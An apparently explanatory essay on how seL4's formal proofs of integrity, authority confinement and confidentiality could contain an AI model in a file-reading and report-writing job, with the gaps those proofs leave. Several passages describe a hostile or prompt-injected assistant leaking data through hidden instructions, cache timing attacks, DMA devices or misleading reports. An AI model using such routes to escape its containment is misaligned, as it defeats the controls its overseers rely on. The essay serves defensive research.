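Sculpt OS 26.10 runs by default on Genode's own microkernel rather than seL4. seL4's theorems do not apply to Genode's kernel. Earlier Sculpt releases relied on kernels from other developers. Genode describes its kernel as smaller than the others it supports and better at scheduling and managing kernel memory.

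Genode's news announcements from January to October 2026 do not mention language models. The folder-and-report configuration is a design based on Genode's documentation, and its limits still need testing with a real assistant. Sculpt OS 26.10 already provides much of the software for such a test. It can run Git, Curl and the GCC compiler directly, though Genode describes these development tools as "not time-tested yet". It also offers VirtualBox 7, so a tester could run an existing harness in a Linux virtual machine.

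## What the seL4 proofs state

Every limit on the assistant depends on the kernel working correctly. Tests find some kernel bugs, but a hostile component can make calls in an order that no test covered. The developers of seL4 therefore wrote proofs about the kernel and checked them with Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The theorems cover what a component can change, how its authority can spread and what it can learn.

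### Refinement

In 2009, Gerwin Klein and others at the Australian research centre NICTA finished a proof that seL4's C code matches its specification. The specification describes mathematically what each system call does, but not how the kernel does it. For instance, it defines what happens when a program makes a call through an endpoint capability that lacks Write.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, explain the proof and its later extensions. The relation between code and specification is called refinement. Write execution(M, s, e) for the set of states that a machine M can reach from state s through the sequence of events e. The C code C refines the abstract specification A if, for every s and e,

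execution(C, s, e) ⊆ execution(A, s, e).

The code does nothing that the specification doesn't allow. Where the specification allows several outcomes, the code may produce any of them.

Nobody can check every sequence of events, so the proof considers one step at a time. Klein and colleagues defined a relation that links states of the C code to states of the abstract specification. They proved that whenever the code takes a step from a linked state, the specification can take a step to a state linked to the code's new one, so the two stay linked however many steps the code takes. The proof has two stages, with a more detailed, executable specification between the abstract one and the code.

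Each step of the proof relies on invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that every kernel operation must preserve. One invariant is that every entry in a queue of threads is a thread. Proving that the operations preserve the invariants took much of the work. The proof also shows that the C code never crashes or uses an invalid address, and it covers a hand-optimised shortcut for short messages between a client and a server.

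A compiler could still introduce mistakes when it turns the C code into machine code. For some platforms, a further proof connects the two, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It relies partly on a different theorem prover and on automatic solvers. According to seL4's web page on the proofs, not every verified configuration has this proof.

Refinement alone does not make the kernel secure, because the code could follow a specification that lets the assistant overwrite anything. But it makes security much easier to prove. Every behaviour of the code is also a behaviour of the specification, so if the specification allows no unauthorised write, the code cannot perform one. The security proofs therefore needed to cover only the specification, which is about 5,000 lines, and not the details of the C code.

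### A policy for the folder-and-report job

Sewell, Winwood and colleagues (2011), in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, proved the two theorems that matter most for a misbehaving component. Both compare the kernel's state with a policy, which is a simplified map of who may do what. A large system can contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, so a designer groups the kernel's objects under a few labels. The policy p is then a set of arrows between labels, each marked with a kind of authority:

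p ⊆ labels × authorities × labels.

The assistant's label covers its thread, its capability table and its private memory. Shared objects get labels of their own. Here is part of the policy, using the arrows that Data61's *Policy_CAMKES_CDL* (2018) assigns to a remote call:

```
assistant --SyncSend, Call, Reset--> reader's endpoint
reader    --Receive, Reset---------> reader's endpoint
reader    --Reply------------------> assistant
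assistant --DeleteDerived----------> reader
assistant --Read-------------------> text frames
reader    --Read, Write------------> text frames
assistant --Read, Write------------> draft frames
writer    --Read-------------------> draft frames
writer    --Read, Write------------> report frames
```

SyncSend is the authority to send a message that waits for a receiver. Reset is included because a component with any capability to an endpoint can sometimes disturb the threads waiting there. DeleteDerived is the authority to delete capabilities derived from one's own, in this case the capability that lets the reader answer the assistant. Another authority, Control, is complete power over the target. For example, a component has Control over another if it holds a capability to the other's thread or to the memory the other is made from.

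The choice of labels affects how much the theorems can rule out. If the draft frames had the same label as the writer's private memory, the assistant's Write arrow would apply to both, and the theorems would no longer rule out the assistant overwriting the writer's code.

A kernel state refines the policy if every authority present in the state has a matching arrow in p, and p also meets some conditions described below. Most authority comes from capabilities, but a page table also gives access to the frames it maps. A thread waiting to send a message also has authority, because the kernel does not check its capability again when the receiver becomes ready.

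The policy may contain arrows that the state doesn't require, which is safe but weakens the theorems. For example, Data61's rules give both sides of a shared memory region Read and Write, since most programs of that kind use the region to signal in both directions. Under those rules, the theorems would allow the assistant to change the text frames, even though its mapping is read-only.

### Integrity and authority confinement

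The subject is the component whose thread is running. Suppose that it makes a kernel call, which takes the kernel from state s to state s′. The two theorems are:

- **Integrity:** if s refines p, then integrity(p, s, s′) holds. This means that every difference between s and s′ is one that p allows the subject to make.
- **Authority confinement:** if s refines p, then s′ refines p too.

Both theorems also assume that the kernel's invariants hold and that the running thread is active unless the kernel is handling an interrupt. The earlier correctness proof established that these conditions hold whenever the kernel starts work.

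The definition of integrity lists the permitted changes. A subject may change anything under its own label. A subject with Write to a frame may change that frame's contents. A subject with SyncSend to an endpoint may place a message in the registers of a thread waiting there and wake that thread. Read does not permit any changes.

So while the assistant is the subject, the PDFs, the report frames and the reader's private memory do not change, apart from any message that the reader is waiting for. The draft frames may change in any way. Authority confinement means that the assistant cannot use a kernel call to gain a Write arrow to the report that isn't already in the policy.

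The report can still change when the writer runs, because the writer is then the subject and the policy allows it to write the report. If the writer copies every draft without checking it, the assistant controls what the report contains, and this violates neither theorem. The theorems limit only what each component does directly, so a reviewer still has to examine the writer's code.

### Any number of calls from any program

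A theorem about one kernel call would be of little use if a thousand calls could add up to something forbidden. Sewell and colleagues therefore proved that integrity is transitive:

integrity(p, s₀, s₁) and integrity(p, s₁, s₂) imply integrity(p, s₀, s₂).

The integrity theorem assumes that a call starts in a state that refines the policy. Authority confinement guarantees that each call also ends in such a state, so the theorem applies to the next call too. After a thousand calls by the assistant, the total change is still one that the policy allows it to make.

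Neither theorem includes any assumption about the component's code. Klein and colleagues modelled a user program as something that may change any memory it can access and make any kernel call, so the proofs cover programs that are "benign, buggy, or malicious". Sewell and colleagues had in mind programs too large to verify, such as a complete Linux system with millions of lines of code.

Ordinary verification is even harder for a language model, because nobody has a precise description of what it should output for every prompt. These theorems don't need such a description, so they apply equally to a model that works as intended, a model that has been fooled and a hostile component. They do require the system to start in a state that refines a suitable policy.

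### Conditions on the policy

The theorems don't hold for every policy. If a policy let the assistant take over the launcher, for instance, the assistant could use the launcher to get capabilities that the policy doesn't give it. Sewell and colleagues therefore required a policy to be well-formed for the subject. The original definition has four conditions, in which u is the subject:

1. **No Control over others:** if (u, Control, y) ∈ p, then y = u.
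2. **Full authority over itself:** (u, a, u) ∈ p for every authority a.
3. **Grant:** if (x, Grant, e) ∈ p and (y, Receive, e) ∈ p, then x and y have Control over each other.
4. **Interrupts:** if an interrupt can notify some object, then u may notify it too.

| Condition | Assistant, reader and writer | Launcher |
|---|---|---|
| No Control over others | Holds, because none has a capability to another's thread, tables or memory | Fails, because it keeps the untyped memory from which it built them |
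| Full authority over itself | Holds once the designer adds the arrows | Holds in the same way |
| Grant | Holds, because no endpoint capability in the job has Grant | Holds if it sends no capabilities through endpoints |
| Interrupts | Holds once the designer adds the arrows | Holds in the same way |

The second condition allows more than the launcher intended, because the policy permits the assistant to rearrange its own capability table even though the launcher withheld the capability it would need to do so. This does not harm other components, because the assistant still has no arrow to anything new.

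The fourth condition exists because an interrupt can arrive while any component is running. If a network card interrupts the processor during the assistant's turn, the kernel notifies the network driver, and that notification is attributed to the assistant in the proof. The policy must therefore permit the assistant to notify the driver.

The first condition applies only to the component that is currently the subject. So the theorems still apply while the assistant runs, even though the launcher has power over it, but they can't be used while the launcher runs.

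### Components joined by Grant

The third condition has the largest practical effect. If the assistant had Grant on the reader's endpoint, so that it could attach capabilities to its messages, the policy would have to give the assistant and the reader Control over each other, which violates the first condition. The only way to satisfy both conditions is to give the two components the same label. The proof then treats them as one component, and the theorems place no limits on what happens inside a label.

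Sewell and colleagues give a reason for each direction. A sender that passes a capability to another component can later take it back, which gives the sender some power over the receiver's capability table. In the other direction, a message may arrive during the receiver's own kernel call, so the receiver seems to have produced new rights for itself, although they came from the sender.

They admit that the condition is stricter than necessary, because a trusted component should be able to send a capability to an untrusted one if the policy already allows the untrusted one to have it. They found this exception "intricate and difficult" to state precisely and had not needed it in practice.

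AI components may need Grant more often than other components do. In a common design, one agent splits a task and hands each part to a helper, along with the access the helper needs. If the agent passes capabilities through endpoints with Grant, the agent and all its helpers count as a single component. The theorems still guarantee protection for everything outside that group, but they don't rule out one helper taking over another. To keep the helpers isolated from each other, the agent would have to ask a trusted launcher to install the capabilities.

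### Remote calls and GrantReply

For years, the Grant condition also affected remote calls, such as the assistant's requests to the reader, because the kernel allowed a call only if the client's endpoint capability had Grant. Every client that could make a call could thus also send capabilities to the server. NICTA's *Access* (2014), part of the proof's source files, also counted the capability to reply as Control over the caller. Client and server therefore had to share a label, and Sewell and colleagues concluded that components that didn't trust each other could not use remote calls.

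seL4 version 11.0.0 (release notes, 2019) introduced GrantReply, an access right that lets a client make calls but not attach capabilities to them. The server can include capabilities in its reply only if its own capability to the endpoint has Grant. A designer can therefore allow calls while blocking capability transfer in both directions.

The proofs also changed. *Types* (Data61, 2020), a later source file, has separate Call, Reply and DeleteDerived authorities, so a reply no longer requires Control. *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems* (Brecknell, 2022) gives the new Grant condition. As before, two components must have Control over each other if one has Grant on an endpoint where the other receives. They must now also have it if one can call an endpoint on which the other has both Receive and Grant.

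The assistant and the reader pass this test, so they can keep separate labels. The assistant has Write and GrantReply on the reader's endpoint, and the reader has only Read, so neither can send the other a capability.

However, the folder-and-report design uses reply objects and scheduling contexts, which exist only in seL4's MCS configuration. Brecknell (2022) pointed out in *MCS*, a November proposal, that this configuration did not follow the new rule. Under MCS, a server could send capabilities in its reply if its reply capability had Grant, whatever its rights on the endpoint, and a server with untyped memory could create such a reply capability for itself. The reader cannot send capabilities this way because it has no untyped memory and the launcher gave it a reply capability without Grant.

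Brecknell thought that denying untyped memory to every server was too severe, and proposed that the kernel check the server's endpoint capability instead. At that time, the integrity theorems covered only kernels without MCS, so they would have applied to the folder-and-report job only if the designer gave up the job's processor-time budgets.

### A trusted manager

Since the launcher fails the first condition, somebody has to examine its behaviour separately. Sewell and colleagues illustrate this with a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks, A and B, which must never exchange information. The device has four components: a timer, a control interface, a router and a router manager. The router is a complete, untrusted Linux system. The manager is small and has access to both networks.

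When the user switches from A to B, the manager destroys the router, removes all its access, and starts a fresh one connected only to B. The old router might have kept secrets it got from A in its memory, but the new one has never had access to A.

The policy is well-formed for the timer, the control interface and the router. While any of these runs, the theorems limit what it can change. When the manager runs, the theorems don't apply, so a separate proof about its code must show that it leaves the system in a state that refines a new well-formed policy, with the router connected to B. The theorems then apply again under the new policy.

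The launcher could replace the assistant between two clients' jobs in the same way. The large and unpredictable part of the system needs no proof, but the launcher does, and that proof could take considerable work to write.

Brecknell's talk on the theorems describes a simpler case, a fixed system in which no component has Control over another after startup. One policy can then be well-formed for all the components, so the theorems apply whichever one is running. If the initial state refines the policy, so does every later state. No manager remains after startup, so nobody has to prove anything about one.

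### Confidentiality

Integrity limits changes, so comparing the states before and after a call is enough to check it. Limits on reading are harder to define because reading data does not change it. Confidentiality therefore relies on noninterference, which requires that a component observe the same things in two possible histories that differ only in a secret.

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, proved a version of it for seL4. They divide the system into partitions, each containing one or more threads with their memory and other objects. The notation q ⇝ r means that information may flow from partition q to partition r. They calculate these flows from the access policy. Roughly, q ⇝ r holds if q can affect anything that r can observe.

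Now write s ~q t if states s and t look the same to partition q, and let r be the partition that is running. Suppose the system moves from s to s′ in one history and from t to t′ in the other. The condition they proved for each step is:

if s ~q t and s ~scheduler t, and also s ~r t whenever r ⇝ q, then s′ ~q t′.

So the state visible to q after a step can depend only on the state visible to q before it, on the scheduler, and on the running partition if that partition may send information to q. Murray and colleagues proved that this single-step condition is equivalent to their full definition, which covers sequences of steps of any length.

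For example, suppose a partition holds the user's private key and a remote-login program, and no information may flow from it to the assistant, directly or through other partitions. Suppose also that two histories differ only in the key. When the login program runs, the assistant's view stays the same in both, even if an attacker controls the program. When the assistant runs, it starts from the same view in both histories and so ends with the same view. The assistant therefore cannot learn the key through memory, messages or the results of kernel calls, though the theorem does not cover timing channels.

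The property's full name is *intransitive* noninterference, because allowing information to flow from the reader to the assistant, and from the assistant to the proxy, doesn't allow the reader to send information straight to the proxy. A designer can use this to force all information through a component that checks it. In the folder-and-report job, the middle component is the assistant, which might pass on a confidential passage because it followed a hidden instruction. The theorem would still hold, so a designer who wants to check outgoing text needs another component between the assistant and the proxy.

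Remote calls also allow more information flow than they seem to, because whether and when the other side answers reveals something to the caller. Murray and colleagues therefore treat information as able to flow both ways between two partitions joined by an ordinary endpoint. One-way flow requires simple notifications or shared memory that only one side can write to.

The confidentiality theorem needs stricter conditions than integrity:

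- The policy must be well-formed for every component, so no launcher with Control over others can remain.
- The scheduler must give partitions fixed turns, so that one partition's activity does not decide when another runs.
- All interrupts except the timer's must be off, because the kernel does not keep the interrupts of different partitions apart. Device drivers have to check their devices repeatedly instead.
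- No component may destroy a channel between partitions, because both sides could notice that it had gone.

The last condition conflicts with revocation. A launcher that takes back the assistant's capabilities after each job changes the channels between components, so the confidentiality theorem does not cover a system that does this. For the theorem to apply, the designer has to fix the partitions and their channels when the system starts. The integrity theorem is less restrictive because it allows a trusted manager to rebuild the system between policies.

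Murray and colleagues also had to remove every choice that the specification left open and whose result a user program could see, because such a choice can leak a secret. Suppose a specification allows the kernel to set a visible number to either 0 or 1. Code that sets it to 0 when a secret bit is 1, and to 1 otherwise, refines that specification but reveals the secret.

### Availability and the starting state

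Availability means that one component cannot deny others the memory and processor time that the kernel manages. Klein and colleagues derive it from the other properties, since isolated partitions cannot use up each other's resources. For time, they also rely on a machine-code analysis, done with a separate tool, to calculate the longest time each kernel call can take. This analysis is not one of the Isabelle theorems.

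This protects components that do not depend on the assistant. The writer's memory is safe from the assistant, but the user gets no report if the assistant never finishes a draft.

All the security theorems start from a state that refines the policy, so the system must reach such a state before they apply. Klein and colleagues describe a proof about a start-up program that reads a capDL description, the list of objects and capabilities introduced with the Microkit, and creates exactly those objects and capabilities. A link between capDL and the security policies then connects the description to the theorems. seL4's page lists this proof, too, as available only in some configurations.

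Brecknell recommends that the tool generating the capDL file also check that the policy is well-formed for every component. Before the assistant first runs, this check could catch a stray Grant right.

### Size and effort

| Proof | Lines of Isabelle | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement from specification to C | part of a collection of about 480,000 lines by 2014 | about 20 person-years, 9 of them on general tools |
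| Integrity and authority confinement | 10,500 | about 10 person-months |
| Information flow | 27,756 | about 51 person-months |

Designing, writing, documenting and testing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The effort figures for the proofs vary between papers. Murray and colleagues put the refinement proof at about 25 person-years. Klein and colleagues later gave 7.4 person-months for the integrity proof and 40.7 for the information flow proof. By any of these figures, the security proofs took far less effort than refinement, because they could be done on the specification instead of the C code.

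About 26 of the 51 person-months for information flow went into the security proof, 23 into removing open choices from the specification, and 2 into the new scheduler. The work also revealed channels that surprised people who had known seL4 for years. One existed because the kernel destroys an object when its last capability is deleted. A partition could delete its own capability to an object to find out whether another partition still had one.

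In proving integrity, Sewell and colleagues found no behaviour that broke the property and did not have to change the kernel. Two earlier attempts to prove that seL4 directly follows the take-grant rules ran into difficulty because a single seL4 call can perform several take-grant steps. The integrity proof avoided this problem by comparing each state with a fixed policy.

Any change to the kernel can invalidate a proof, so the developers have to keep the proofs up to date. In July 2025 they extended the security theorems on Arm processors to a new type of capability, according to the files for seL4's *Access Control Proof*. seL4's page says that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009, or a violation of integrity since the integrity proof was finished. The same page reports small defects in every kind of kernel code that the proofs do not cover.

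## What the proofs leave open

It is tempting to draw a simple conclusion from the seL4 theorems: the kernel has a proof, the component is isolated, so it can do no harm outside its own domain. That conclusion needs more premises:

1. The machine runs a configuration of seL4 that the proofs cover.
2. The hardware, and the kernel code that the proofs leave out, behave as the proofs assume.
3. No device can write to memory that the kernel is protecting.
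4. The component can learn secrets only through channels that the proofs model.
5. The other programs on the machine are correct, and the policy grants only what the designer intended.
6. A component that stays within its rights does no harm.

The last premise is false for the folder-and-report assistant, which can write a misleading report using only the access it needs. Whether the other five are true depends on the machine and how the designer sets it up.

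### Which configurations the proofs cover

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified" software. With seL4, the meaning depends on the configuration, a combination of processor, board and kernel options. Processors differ in operations such as mapping a page, so each type needs its own proofs.

The table shows the status of the proofs in late 2026. It combines seL4's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements from Proofcraft (2026), a company founded in 2021 by leaders of the seL4 proofs. The machine-code column is based on Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

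| Configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V with MCS | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No | No |
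| 64-bit Arm with MCS | In progress | No | No | No |
| Several cores | In progress | No | No | No |

*Verified Configurations* still describes both of the 2026 results as unfinished, so a reader who checks only that page will underestimate the coverage.

If the folder-and-report laptop has an Intel or AMD processor, the x86 row applies. The kernel's C code follows its specification on x86, but nobody has proved that the specification stops one component from changing another's memory. The specification may well prevent this, since the same design does on Arm and RISC-V. The x86 proof also leaves out the hand-optimised shortcut for short messages.

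Features outside the verified configurations have had serious bugs. seL4 uses Intel's VT-x hardware support to run Linux in a virtual machine on x86, and the proofs don't cover the kernel code for this. According to the seL4 Foundation, that code had a flaw in versions 13 to 15. The program managing a virtual machine could work with the system inside it to make the kernel jump to an address they chose, which let them run any code in privileged mode. Heiser wrote in March 2026 that such a manager cannot break isolation and is not part of the trusted computing base. On x86 this was wrong until version 16.0.0 fixed the flaw in July.

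No security proof covers MCS yet, so a designer has to choose between processor-time budgets and the integrity theorem. Systems built on the Microkit also lack the theorem, because the Microkit needs MCS for its scheduling contexts. Heiser expects the MCS verification to finish in 2027.

All the finished proofs are for a single processor core. Proofcraft is extending them to a multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of seL4. For now, a designer who wants the proofs to apply has to leave the other cores idle.

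### Code and hardware that the proofs assume

Even the proofs for the best-covered configuration rest on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. On Arm, the proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code in the kernel are correct. These lines are mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for controlling hardware. The proofs also leave out about 1,200 lines of boot code, which set up the kernel's initial state.

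The proofs also assume that the kernel correctly manages the caches of recently used memory and page-table entries. The developers have reviewed these parts of the kernel by hand.

The proofs give slightly weaker assurance about virtual memory. They assume that memory behaves normally while the kernel is running. To justify this assumption, the developers listed the conditions the kernel must meet and proved that it meets them, but Isabelle cannot check that the list is complete.

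The 32-bit Arm bug that version 16.0.0 fixed, which let a program crash even some verified kernels, shows how an assumption can fail. A program could trigger it as follows:

1. The program adds a page table to its address space and maps a frame through it.
2. It removes the page table. The frame is no longer at its old address, but the program's capability to the frame still records that address.
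3. It asks the kernel to perform cache maintenance on the frame, such as writing cached data back to main memory.
4. The kernel runs the processor's cache instruction on the old address without checking that the frame is still there. The processor raises a fault inside the kernel, and the whole system crashes.

The developers had proved that the C code never crashes, assuming that cache operations do not affect the kernel's behaviour. That assumption is true only if the kernel uses those operations correctly. Here it did not, so the kernel crashed even though the theorem was still valid. Four months before the fix, Heiser had written that a verified seL4 could have "no kernel exceptions, crashes or other undefined behavior", but the same article listed correct assembly code among the assumptions.

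The crash stops every component but does not let an attacker read or change their data. The folder-and-report assistant could not have caused it, because the launcher gave it no untyped memory and no capabilities to its page tables. Withholding capabilities therefore also reduces how much kernel code a hostile component can reach.

Gerwin Klein (2024) told a mailing list that a similar flaw, in cache maintenance on 64-bit Arm, had affected every version from 5.0.0 until 13.0.0, released in July 2024. The 32-bit flaw remained for another two years.

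Version 16.0.0 also fixed a bug in how the kernel saves one register when it switches between guest operating systems on Arm. With exact timing, one guest could overwrite a value that another was about to read. This bug too affected verified configurations, because the proofs assume that switching works. The 64-bit Arm kernel has had an integrity proof since April 2025, so the bug was a small violation of integrity on a kernel with a proof of that property.

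For the next release, 17.0.0, the developers audited the unproved code in verified configurations. According to seL4's news page, Anthropic reported a number of the issues that the release addressed.

The hardware can fail as well. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which may belong to another component or to the kernel. A hostile component could attempt this using only its own memory. Heiser writes that the proofs' guarantees no longer hold in such cases.

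Firmware, the software that starts the machine and loads the kernel, is another unproved layer. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware, and warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. seL4's proofs cover only what happens after the correct kernel is in memory, so they don't apply if the firmware loads an altered one.

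### Devices with direct memory access

Many disk controllers and network cards use direct memory access (DMA), which bypasses the processor's memory protection. An attacker who controls a driver could give its device the address of a capability table instead of a data buffer, and the device would overwrite the table.

The proofs assume that devices never use direct memory access (DMA) to reach memory they shouldn't. A designer can leave out DMA devices, verify their drivers, or use an IOMMU to restrict the memory each device can reach. The IOMMU is the most practical choice for existing drivers, but no verified configuration covers it. A mistake in the kernel code that sets it up could therefore give a device access to all memory.

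According to seL4's *Microkit Release 2.3.0*, the Microkit left the IOMMU off on x86 until that release. Anyone who took over an x86 driver for a DMA device could have used the device to change any other component. The IOMMU is now on by default, and a designer has to list the memory that each device may use. A driver without a list stops working, which is safer than letting its device access any memory.

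Even a driver without DMA may halt the whole system on some processors if it writes to a read-only device register. Under seL4's listed assumptions, designers must verify such drivers or put a verified component between the driver and the device.

A machine that runs its own language model usually needs a GPU, a chip that does many calculations in parallel. The GPU fetches the model and the prompts by DMA, so seL4's assumptions apply to it as they do to a network card. A modern GPU driver is very hard to verify because it is many times the size of seL4. If the machine needs the GPU, the remaining option is to contain the GPU and its driver. LionsOS can run an unmodified Linux driver in a virtual machine behind an IOMMU, and Heiser's example of a shop's point-of-sale system uses a Linux graphics driver in this way.

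For the folder-and-report job, a designer could put the GPU, its Linux driver and the model in one component, and use the IOMMU to restrict the GPU to that component's memory. An attacker who took over the driver could choose every word the model appeared to write, but Alhindi's threat model allows for that. The attacker could not reach the report file or the private key if the IOMMU and its set-up code worked correctly.

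This would not protect two users of the same GPU from each other. The GPU has its own memory, which its driver and firmware divide between jobs, so one user's prompt could leak to another user without violating any seL4 theorem. Giving each user a separate GPU would avoid this. The GPU that runs the model should also not draw the user's screen, because whoever controls that GPU could read or change what the user sees.

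### Timing channels

Timing channels do not affect the integrity theorem. But the confidentiality theorem covers only the channels in its hardware model, which the developers acknowledge is incomplete.

Suppose the remote-login program, which uses the private key, takes turns with the assistant on one processor core. No capability connects them. A hostile assistant could still spy on the login program through the cache:

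1. The assistant fills the cache with its own data.
2. The login program runs, and its memory accesses push some of that data out.
3. The assistant reads its data again and times each read. The slow reads show which parts of the cache the login program used.

If the login program's memory accesses depend on the key, many timing measurements could reveal it. The attack requires precise timing, so a fooled model could carry it out only with a tool for running code.

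Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes time protection, a defence that Qian Ge and others developed for seL4. The kernel partitions the large caches outside the core by giving each program memory that uses a different part of them. When it switches programs, it flushes the small caches and similar storage inside the core, so the next program always finds them in the same state. It also waits until a fixed time before completing the switch, because the duration of the flush could otherwise reveal what the previous program had done.

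Common processors lack some of the hardware this needs. Ge tested x86 and two Arm platforms, which had no way to flush many of the stores inside the core. Some could not be turned off either, so some channels could not be closed. On x86, a program could flush the smallest cache only by flushing all the others too, which is very slow. No platform had a hardware instruction for waiting until a fixed time, though waiting in software worked well in tests. Sison's group and ETH Zürich now have all the missing features on a RISC-V research platform called Cheshire.

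Shared memory makes time protection harder. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) discusses a page that one program writes and another may only read. Information should flow only from the first program to the second, but the second program's reads change what is in the cache. The first program can then time its own accesses to find out whether the second used the page. The text frames in the folder-and-report job are shared this way, so the assistant could signal to the reader component by choosing which parts of the text to read.

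Varun Sethu tested three solutions on existing hardware in 2025. Copying the data between separate areas was slow, reserving part of the cache for shared memory wasted space, and clearing the shared data from the cache by loading other data still leaked information. Cheshire can flush selected parts of its large cache instead.

The proof of time protection was still unfinished in June 2026. Researchers published a formal definition in 2023. Their original plan for seL4 also took account of the kernel's own memory accesses, which leave traces in the cache too. The specification would record every address that the kernel touches, and they would prove that

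touched addresses ⊆ addresses belonging to the running partition.

Work on the proof is starting with systems whose partitions may not communicate at all, and one-way channels are planned for later. The finished theorem would apply only to processors with the new hardware.

The existing confidentiality theorem requires a fixed schedule of turns, which used to be part of the kernel image and could never change. Since seL4 version 15.0.0, a system can switch between several fixed schedules, for example one with long turns while virtual machines start up and another with shorter turns later. Proofcraft implemented and verified this change.

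Timing channels are rarely the easiest way for the assistant to leak a PDF, because the assistant can already send text to its model. They matter more for a component with no outgoing connection, such as the reader, and for short secrets such as keys.

### What user programs can rely on

The designer might want a proof that the writer never saves a report longer than two pages. Such a proof has to state exactly what each kernel call does for the writer. Programmers learn this from the English descriptions in seL4's reference manual, but Sison points out that nobody has yet proved that the formal specification matches them.

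Proofs about programs usually rely on statements of the form {P} c {Q}, called Hoare triples. Such a triple means that if P is true before call c, then Q is true when c returns. For Recv, the call that receives a message or signal, one triple might be:

{a signal with badge 7 is waiting} Recv {the caller has badge 7, and the rest of its memory is unchanged}

Researchers have verified the main loop of the Microkit's library, which passes incoming messages to a component's own code. To do so, they had to assume that seL4 satisfies triples like this one.

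The proof is harder if no signal is waiting, because Recv then returns only after another program sends one. The proof has to combine the kernel entry that puts the caller to sleep, any number of unrelated calls and interrupts, and the signal that wakes the caller, and show that the unrelated events do not change the caller's state. Sison found no earlier kernel project that had done this for a call that waits for another program, and describes proofs for some first cases on seL4 as almost complete.

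This gap is a missing proof, not a known bug, and it does not weaken the integrity theorem. But any proof that the writer is correct will depend on unproved statements about the kernel until Sison's group finishes this work.

### Drivers, servers and the policy

Most of the code behind the folder-and-report job runs above the kernel, including the launcher, the file system, the disk driver, the writer and the proxy. If the proxy accepts any address, the assistant can send the PDFs anywhere, even though every seL4 theorem still holds.

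Small components are easier to verify. According to Heiser, the effort grows roughly with the square of the size of the specification. Splitting a specification of size n into k equal modules could reduce the effort from n² to

k(n/k)² = n²/k,

so ten modules would need a tenth of the work. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than n. Still, LionsOS components are small enough to make verification realistic. One of its network drivers has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver for the same device. Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to finish in 2027.

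The security theorems assume that the system starts in a state that matches the policy. Microkit 2.3.0 fixed a bug that made the start-up program allocate the wrong memory for some regions at high addresses. A bug like this could break the assumption before the assistant runs, and the theorems would then not apply. *Verified Configurations* lists a proof of system start-up for only one configuration, on 32-bit Arm.

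With a few extra lines in the configuration file, a designer using the same Microkit release can give one protection domain a capability to another's thread, for example to build a scheduler. The first domain then has Control over the second, so the integrity theorem no longer applies while the first domain runs.

The policy may also fail to express what the user wants. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to construct, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. seL4's developers can spend years on one specification because every system built on the kernel uses it. The assistant's policy may change with every job, which leaves far less time to check each one.

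### The dispute over provable safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proofs are the only way to guarantee control of advanced AI, because even a superintelligent system "can't do what's provably impossible". They propose that AI should write programs together with proofs that the programs meet a specification, and that secure hardware should run only programs that come with such a proof. A small, simple checker can reject a false proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4 as an example of what people have proved with "gargantuan effort", and expect AI to do such work quickly and on a large scale. They would also apply the method to drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories.

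Most of the criticism concerns these physical systems. Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, its engineers used a verification tool to rule out faults within the software, but nobody had a proof that the spacecraft would land. By one analysis Dickson cites, perfect software would remove only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of the human body far beyond current science. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, makes the same point about DNA but is "broadly a fan" of using AI to develop verified software.

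A commenter objected that Dickson's essay attacks a stronger proposal than its targets made. Some of the targets' examples are much narrower, such as a synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues more broadly that even if someone built a safe AI, proving it safe would be impossible. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove in advance that a practical system would stay close to its original goal.

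Goertzel's doubt is about proofs of an AI's own behaviour, whereas seL4's theorems describe the kernel and apply to any program running on it, whatever its goals. The doubt therefore does not apply to an isolation kernel. Dickson's argument does, because the proofs assume that real hardware matches a model. A processor is much easier to model than a human body, since its manufacturer designs it to follow a written specification, but it can still deviate from that specification. *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

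Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would make software proofs much cheaper, and events have supported them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Similar work might remove some of the assumptions in seL4's proofs. seL4's developers see no obstacle in principle to verifying the assembly, cache and boot code, and other groups have already verified code of this kind.

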